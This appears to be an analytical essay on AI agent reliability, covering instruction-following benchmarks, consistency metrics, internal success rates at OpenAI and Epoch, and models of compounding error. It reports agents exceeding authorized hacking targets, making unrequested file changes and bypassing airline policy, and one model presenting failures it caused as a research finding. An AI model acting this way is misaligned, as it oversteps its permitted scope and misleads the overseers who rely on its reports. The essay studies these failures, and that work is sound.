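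The improvement is large enough to trust despite the small number of runs (Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro). But instructions to include particular words are unusually easy to follow, because one required word seldom rules out another, whereas a length limit may conflict with a demand for detail. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tests constraints that must all be met at once and describes the decline in compliance as a phase transition, meaning a sudden change. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) adds that IFScale does not track how compliance changes during a long answer. A required word needs to appear only once, but an agent told not to delete anything must comply at every step.

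An average score also doesn't show how often a model follows every instruction. At 99% compliance, a model misses about 50 of 5,000 instructions. If misses are independent, it has a 90% chance of following all ten instructions in a set of ten important ones, but only a 37% chance of following all the instructions in a set of a hundred. IFScale treats every required word as equally important, so it can't show whether models are more likely to follow the instructions that matter most.

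Instructions that change or conflict are a separate difficulty. *Instruction Capacity* describes a test called PI-LLM, in which repeated updates change the values of up to 46 items and the model must report each item's latest value. With up to 400 updates per item, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. An agent faces a similar problem when a user revises a request several times and the old versions remain in its context. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent partway through a job as a new goal and lost the original request or its constraints. It reports that GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements without dropping the wider task, but gives no supporting figure.

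OpenAI tested whether models stay within a task's limits when that conflicts with finishing the task. It gave them hard or impossible hacking exercises and checked whether they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test after a known incident, so the result shows that OpenAI could remove a failure it was looking for, but is weaker evidence about conflicts nobody has thought to test.

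Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 are more mixed. The model ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessors. But on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark that penalizes any change outside the files a task concerns, it scored lower when Anthropic let it reason longer. It solved more problems but also made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. A short instruction to be brief reduced these unrequested changes.

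### What produced the gains

Reasoning before answering is the change with the clearest evidence. In the original IFScale results, models that reason first generally stayed accurate longest as the number of instructions grew, and in Chroma's tests reasoning raised scores on both short and long inputs. Reasoning gives a model the chance to list what it needs, look for each item and check its draft. It is also slow, with o3 taking 26 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 220 seconds for one with 250. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences between models, however. Grok 3, without reasoning, included 61.9% of 500 required words, almost as many as o3 at 62.8%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 included only 30.9%.

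Training on long inputs also helps, as the experiment with Mistral-7B showed on a small scale. Reinforcement learning can help further when a program can check the answer. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method suits tasks such as including required words or finding planted passages, because developers can generate unlimited exercises of any length. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. If checkable exercises produced much of the improvement, progress on instructions that no program can check, such as "keep the tone respectful", may be slower than these benchmarks suggest.

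Better harnesses have reduced how much a model has to hold in its context. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements that the notes left out. This addresses the failure Summer Yue suspected with her inbox, that a summary had dropped her instruction to wait for approval, but only if the agent runs the search. Newer models also seem to make better use of such notes. When Anthropic let its models save files as memory while playing a card game, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

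### Whether the decline has gone or moved

The decline in performance can disappear on a test of fixed difficulty and length. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect MRCR score between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and several models followed all 500 of IFScale's instructions. The decline returns with more text or more instructions, and it returns sooner on tasks that require combining information. So models now handle more text and more instructions before their performance drops. For simple instructions, the number they can handle before that drop rose roughly tenfold in under a year.

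This is what one would expect if the problem is contingent. If attention or the number of instructions set a fixed limit, successive models should have stalled at about the same point, however their developers trained them. Cost has not stopped the progress either. Arize's calls to GPT-5.5, many with thousands of instructions, averaged about 40 cents each. Every model will probably fail at some context length or number of instructions, but that matters in practice only if real jobs reach that point and the agent can't divide the work or look things up again.

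The evidence is weaker for the long jobs in which agents do the most damage. In these jobs, the context fills with tool results, revised requests and the agent's own mistakes, which models tend to repeat. The benchmarks contain little of this material. Models can also improve in general without improving at these skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed more of IFScale's 500 instructions than the newer Claude Opus 4 did (52.7% against 44.6%), and Opus 4.6 later outscored Opus 4.7 on MRCR. Developers can evidently reduce these failures through training, but the failures can return when developers improve something else.

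## Are agents becoming dependable as fast as they become capable?

To find out whether an agent will perform the same way tomorrow as it did today, researchers have to repeat the same tasks, change the conditions slightly and see which runs fail. Average scores on tests of memory and instruction following don't measure this consistency, even when they rise. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, ran such repeated tests on 15 models that came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy climbed steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Newer evidence from real work suggests that agents are becoming more dependable at well-defined jobs, though more slowly than capability benchmarks would suggest. They are still undependable at jobs that call for judgement.

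### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. Engineers in these industries care about four properties of a system: whether it behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it keeps working when conditions change (robustness), whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). The researchers split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

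| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and computing vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal |
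| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close the confidence on each task comes to the actual result |
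| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to what users mean when they complain that an agent works one day and fails the next. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula is based on the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 1/4 and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)².

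| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 1 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 |

The researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so an agent that always fails a task scores the same as one that always completes it. Of two agents with 90% accuracy, one that always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while one with a 90% chance of solving each task scores 0.64. Even an agent that fails only one run in five loses almost two thirds of the score for that task. Four readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint, and the final version corrects it.

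The researchers ran each task only five times, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task, its expected consistency score over five runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/5. An agent with an even chance of succeeding at every task would therefore score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and, after each one, reports a 70% chance that it succeeded. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the failures. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident after successes than after failures. A user who wants to check only the doubtful results needs an agent with good discrimination.

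The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

### What two years of new models changed

The researchers used two benchmarks. One was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the set of airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. They repeated each task. They also had a language model write five rewordings of every instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats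 that the tools used.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured customer-service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They add that benchmark difficulty or the way they ran the tests may also have contributed to the difference.

Consistency was the weakest area. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

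In the robustness tests, most models coped almost perfectly with broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The newest models handled rewording modestly better. A test with one fixed wording cannot detect this weakness, but users will encounter it when they phrase requests in their own way.

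Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. So on open-ended work, a recent agent may estimate reasonably well how often it fails but be unable to tell which of its attempts failed.

Safety also improved, with the most recent leading models breaking rules on τ-bench much less often than earlier ones. The researchers checked whether agents made unauthorized changes, got amounts of money wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but even a few serious ones would be a problem for an airline.

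Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often just as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Why consistency might lag

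Rabanser and colleagues give several reasons why their results could be misleading. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and tried only one harness on each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics or weights.

They also set temperature, which controls how randomly a program draws the next token, to zero where they could. This removes most of the randomness, but they warn that agents may be less reliable at the higher settings that sometimes give the best accuracy. Developers don't let users change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings. Newer models are more likely to be reasoning models, so the comparison over time may be between older models with little randomness and newer ones with more. This can't be the main explanation,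 since the reasoning models were more reliable.

A more serious problem is that the formula for outcome consistency can lower a model's score when the model begins to solve tasks it used to fail. If successive models solve a hard task 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, their outcome consistency on it is 0.64, 0 and 0.64. The formula may also explain part of the finding about size, since a small model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it.

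The results by difficulty fit this explanation. For most agents, consistency either rose or fell steadily from GAIA's easy tasks to its hard ones. It would rise for a weak agent as tasks become too hard for it to solve, and fall for a strong agent as tasks approach the limit of its ability.

The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs on METR's tasks were unanimous, so outcome consistency on those tasks must be at least 0.83. METR's tasks vary so much in length that a given agent always solves or always fails many of them. Low consistency on GAIA and τ-bench shows that agents are erratic near the limit of their ability, which has been rising quickly.

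Consistency may also lag because developers have not trained for it. The researchers argue, on a Princeton-hosted page about the project's findings, that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately worked on them, and that the lack of progress on consistency and discrimination suggests nobody has yet targeted either. If so, the lag is not inevitable.

Ordinary training already favours consistency to some extent. Reinforcement learning rewards each successful attempt, so a model that solves an exercise half the time earns more reward by solving it every time. But developers who aim for high average accuracy have no particular reason to prioritise this. Raising ten tasks from 0% to 50% adds as much to the average as raising ten tasks from 50% to 100%, but the first change lowers outcome consistency on those tasks from 1 to 0, while the second raises it from 0 to 1. A developer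 who wants the highest average will take whichever gain is easier. The study measured finished models and did not train any for consistency, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Another objection is that variation is not always a fault. Two programmers can fix the same bug in a different order, and a writer may want several different drafts. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for creative work and suggest leaving out the action metrics there. Measures of variation in actions and resources make up two ninths of their overall score, so an agent that scored 0.5 on both and was perfect in every other respect would get 0.89 overall. Harmless variation can therefore lower the overall score a little, but it cannot explain low outcome consistency, which depends only on whether runs succeed. Varied paths may also make more work for an auditor who has to check how an agent reached each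 result, even when every answer is right.

Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that reliability is redundant once an agent is capable enough. This is mathematically true of outcome consistency, which can't be lower than (2A − 1)² for an agent with average accuracy A. The minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, which is almost no constraint, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent can therefore be very inconsistent only when its accuracy is moderate. But high accuracy under fixed conditions does not guarantee that an agent will handle a reworded request, or that its rare failures will be mild.

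The study's results also stop at mid-2026, with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which did much better than their predecessors on other tests.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tasks that somebody has prepared for testing. A company that employs agents cares more about whether they finish the jobs its staff hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, looks at this for the company's own researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed these shares of jobs without anyone stepping in:

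| Time the job would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress for seven months, but in October failures still outnumbered successes in both groups. On jobs of two to four hours, the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

The mix of jobs changed over the same period, so stronger models may not explain all of the improvement. If researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same. That would still be useful, and researchers could learn this only because some failures are predictable. If researchers instead grew more ambitious and handed over harder jobs, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

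Success also depended heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. A single reliability figure for research would hide this difference.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. The Rundown AI reports that each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. But some researchers complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

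Agents can be used this heavily despite low reliability because a person reviews the results. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about coding assistants, which spread widely while still making many mistakes. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may work well as an assistant to a person but be too unreliable to replace one.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure can therefore rise even if Claude doesn't finish jobs alone more often. It also relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

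### Why benchmark forecasts overshoot

Naam thinks figures like OpenAI's discredit forecasts built on METR's chart. To compare them, Naam estimates models' METR horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of models' general ability. At 80% success, the estimated horizon is 33 times what OpenAI's data imply for the same model and 41 times what Google's data imply. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, the ratios are 111 and 114.

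Naam's reconstruction for the leading models on 1 September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the reconstructed horizon is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark extrapolations or *AI 2027* would predict.

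OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose each rate applies at the logarithmic midpoint of its time band, about 2.8 hours for the shorter jobs and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. METR's formula then gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two hours and 13 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months on METR's chart. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of only 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

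If those figures are roughly right, the length of job that OpenAI's agents can complete 50% of the time has more than doubled, while the length they can complete 80% of the time has hardly changed. This would be a clear case of capability growing faster than reliability. But the calculation fits each curve to only two points, so the data can't test the curve's shape, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest jobs in the table. The October figure is at least close to Naam's 12 minutes.

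One of the three replies to the critique that Naam answers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. Converting an index score into hours does add error, but the gap doesn't depend on that conversion. METR's own 50% horizon for the best recent agents is about a working week, roughly 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's rates.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot check this. Naam criticizes the company for having METR remove the most informative evidence from an assessment of its research. Such a lead would also do little to explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than their benchmark results suggest.

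The third reply is that some tasks may be impossible. METR knows that people can do most of its tasks, because people have done them. A researcher's list of jobs may include some that nobody could complete, such as speeding up a program that is already as fast as the hardware allows. If a share q of the jobs is impossible and an agent solves a share p of the rest, its overall success rate is (1 − q)p. If a tenth of the jobs are impossible, the agent must solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, it must solve all the others, so even an extremely capable agent would have no 80% horizon.

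If 19% of jobs were impossible, the 80% horizon would shorten about 40-fold, given the slope of GPT-5's curve. That is more than Naam's entire gap for OpenAI at 80%. But the 50% horizon would shorten by less than half, and the gap there is about 18-fold. Impossible jobs could therefore explain the gap at 80%, but most of the gap at 50% must have other causes, unless impossible jobs are much more common among the longer ones.

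Part of the remaining gap comes from how task length is measured. Because METR times people who are new to a project, a one-hour task by its measure is probably easier than a one-hour task by OpenAI's. Missing information also explains some of the difference between benchmarks and real work. A request to an agent at work may leave out facts that METR's instructions would include, and if the researcher has to supply them, the agent has not completed the job unaided.

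These explanations make Naam's 33-fold ratio a poor measure of how much METR overstates what agents can do, but they don't make the forecasts reliable. The success rates at OpenAI are a better starting point for predicting when companies can leave agents alone with a day's work, because real workplaces also have vague requests and impossible jobs.

### Work without a clear check

METR found evidence in 2025 that tidy tasks make agents look better. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it rated its tasks for features that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they improved at about the same rate on both.

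Later in 2025, METR compared automatic marking with holistic review, in which a person judges whether the work is good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, and its code often passed the automatic tests. But none of the code METR then reviewed was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing tests and poor documentation. The automatic tests missed these problems because they checked only whether the code ran correctly.

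In its November 2026 update, METR went further by setting tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

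This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good, and experts may disagree even then. So models get far less practice at judgement in training, and the feedback on that practice is slower and noisier.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a similar trial on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models tried 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or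 revised every one of those pieces if an employee had handed it in.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a graphic that was meant to match Epoch's style, although it had many examples to follow. GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

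A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and a write-up existed could have passed that work. The error also differs from those in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, where an agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next. Astra's experiment might go wrong in the same way every time, and only a user who knew enough to doubt the result would notice.

In November Epoch tested six models, including the next-generation Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its employee standard either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Those two have the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. An average over about a dozen tasks at one organization is weak evidence about office work in general, but it fits what METR found with different tasks.

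A pass mark of 100% can also hide progress. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in an earlier test, AI failed all of the tasks. By October the best models met about two thirds of the criteria in Epoch's larger trial, though the two sets of tasks differ. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from that trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test demanding, but the average then leaves out the work where agents have become most dependable.

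### Where the gap is narrowing

Agents have become most dependable where a job is small, well defined and easy to check. Chart-making at Epoch and monitoring training runs at OpenAI are both jobs of this kind, although the monitoring agent handles 79% of the work unaided and someone still has to catch the rest. Checking also limits the harm from the errors that remain. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others.

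The best models now do much better than the rest on longer work under organizational rules. The ORGWorld benchmark simulates nine-hour workdays in which agents must handle changing responsibilities without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Such a wide gap among models of the same period suggests that most of the failures are avoidable, since a limit built into the work would hold the best models back too. But even the best model fails about three days in ten, which is too often for an employer to leave it unsupervised.

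The kinds of failure are changing as well. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) no longer complains of simple errors or made-up facts in the newest Claude model. Mollick considers it close to human experts on most intellectual work at a computer, with weak spots that are harder to describe. This is only one experienced user's impression, but GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment at Epoch is a good example of such a weak spot. Failures of this kind may be rarer than the old ones yet harder to catch, because a reviewer has to follow the reasoning as well as check the facts.

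It is too early to say how fast agents' judgement is improving, because METR's judgement tasks are new and Epoch has published only two rounds of its trial, a month apart. By mid-2026, agents had not clearly become better at telling whether they had succeeded or failed at open-ended tasks. This matters most for unsupervised work, because an agent that can't recognize its own failures can't ask for help with them. By Naam's measure, the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work was still growing in October. Developers have narrowed it fastest where a program or a rule can define success, but have yet to show they can do the same where only an expert can judge the result.

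## Must errors accumulate over a long task?

A job that takes a person a week can involve thousands of small steps. An agent that rarely fails at any one step may still fail at the job, because a single bad mistake can ruin everything after it. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning to argue that language models of the current kind were doomed. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that nobody repairs the mistakes. By 2026 the best agents could run a simulated business for a year despite making many mistakes.

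### The argument from multiplication

LeCun argues that errors accumulate token by token in autoregressive language models, in which each token helps to determine the next. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces posts in which LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but denies that it can eliminate the problem. LeCun thinks the solution is a model that does not write token by token.

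The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error can be repaired, n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to one half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at which overall success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
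| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The formula assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, meaning a mistake is equally likely whatever has happened before. LeCun states the independence assumption explicitly in the version of his slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the rest as an empirical question. Many systems now work with a verifier, a program that checks their output, and their errors may be fixable and may depend on earlier ones.

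*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a newer, similar argument that does not assume a single error rate. It argues that writing token by token lowers the best reliability a model can reach, by an amount that varies with how strongly the parts of the answer depend on one another.

Optimists can use LeCun's formula too. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the tasks an agent can finish ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how accurate each step must be for task length to keep doubling. To have an even chance of completing 64 steps, an agent needs 98.92% accuracy per step. It needs 99.46% for 128 steps and 99.73% for 256. Each doubling requires about half the improvement of the one before. Scores on a test of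 short questions would therefore seem to be levelling off while the tasks the agent could finish kept getting longer at the same exponential rate.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a plan. So they supplied the plan and all the knowledge it required. Each model got a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn it received one word and had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

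The first tests used models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of answering every turn correctly through turn 15. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

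The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. The growing context or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, smaller models still did somewhat worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Errors in the record made models of every size less accurate, and more errors lowered accuracy further.

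Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. The errors are therefore not independent, and LeCun's formula is too optimistic for these models.

Reasoning models largely avoided self-conditioning. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may make models less likely to continue the pattern of earlier turns. Another possible reason they give is that the context left out the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning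 in models without reasoning, so a harness can help by trimming the context.

Reasoning also let models add up far more numbers in a single turn. The large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it corrected none of them, it made about one error in every 9,750 steps.

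But a model that escapes self-conditioning doesn't necessarily recover from its errors. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. So after one mistake, a model can be accurate in every later turn and still finish with the wrong answer. The task is also much simpler than an agent's usual work, and an agent could avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the sum. The researchers present their findings as observations about current models, which further training might change.

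### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a way to test the idea on METR's data. An agent's steps vary in size, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures progress through a task in human working time. The model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of the task is the same however much of it the agent has already done. The chance of success then halves at regular intervals, as the number of atoms does in a radioactive material. For a task of length t and an agent whose 50% horizon is h, it is

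S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also fixes the horizon at every other success rate:

p-horizon = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the November 2026 pace of doubling, the delay would be about 22 months.

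Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The fit suggested that long tasks are chains of smaller ones in which one failure makes the whole task fail, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. METR's human testers succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which last eight half-lives. (Ord gives 6.25%, but under the model that is the figure for six hours.) They succeeded at more than 20%. They may have been better than agents at correcting their errors. But the human results also combine people of different ability, and the stronger ones would keep the average up on long tasks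 even if each person's hazard rate were constant.

METR's later figures don't fit the constant rate well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. But the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies a ratio of about a fifth, and GPT-5's ratio was 0.18. In METR's enlarged collection of tasks, 19 of the 20 models that Zhao analysed had a ratio of a quarter or less, whereas noise around a third would have put some models above it.

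Odd failures on easy tasks account for part of the difference. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6's ratio would rise from roughly a tenth to more than a fifth, which is still well short of a third.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A low ratio means that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant hazard rate would predict. In January 2026 the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

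S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out.

Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord explained that this finding persuaded him to give up the constant rate. The models' k values clustered around 0.6 and changed little from one generation to the next. Newer models improved because their hazard rate was lower throughout the task. People had a k of about 0.37, so their risk fell faster than the agents'.

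The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three curves give the following:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 6% |
| METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope | 1.8 hours | 2.1 minutes | 13% |

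METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He reports that when both are fitted to real results, their estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time can differ 20-fold. Ord concludes that nobody knows this length, although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

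If the hazard rate really fell during a task, an agent that got through the first few hours would be fairly safe, and long tasks would be less of a problem than LeCun's argument suggests. But a curve drawn through many different tasks can't establish this, because the rate can seem to fall only because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent completes 47% of the one-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy. If the overall rate were constant, it would complete 22% of the two-hour tasks (0.47²), but it completes 44%, because it has already failed almost all the hard ones by the end of the first hour.

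Real tasks also differ in this way. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks close to its 50% horizon and always failed at others.

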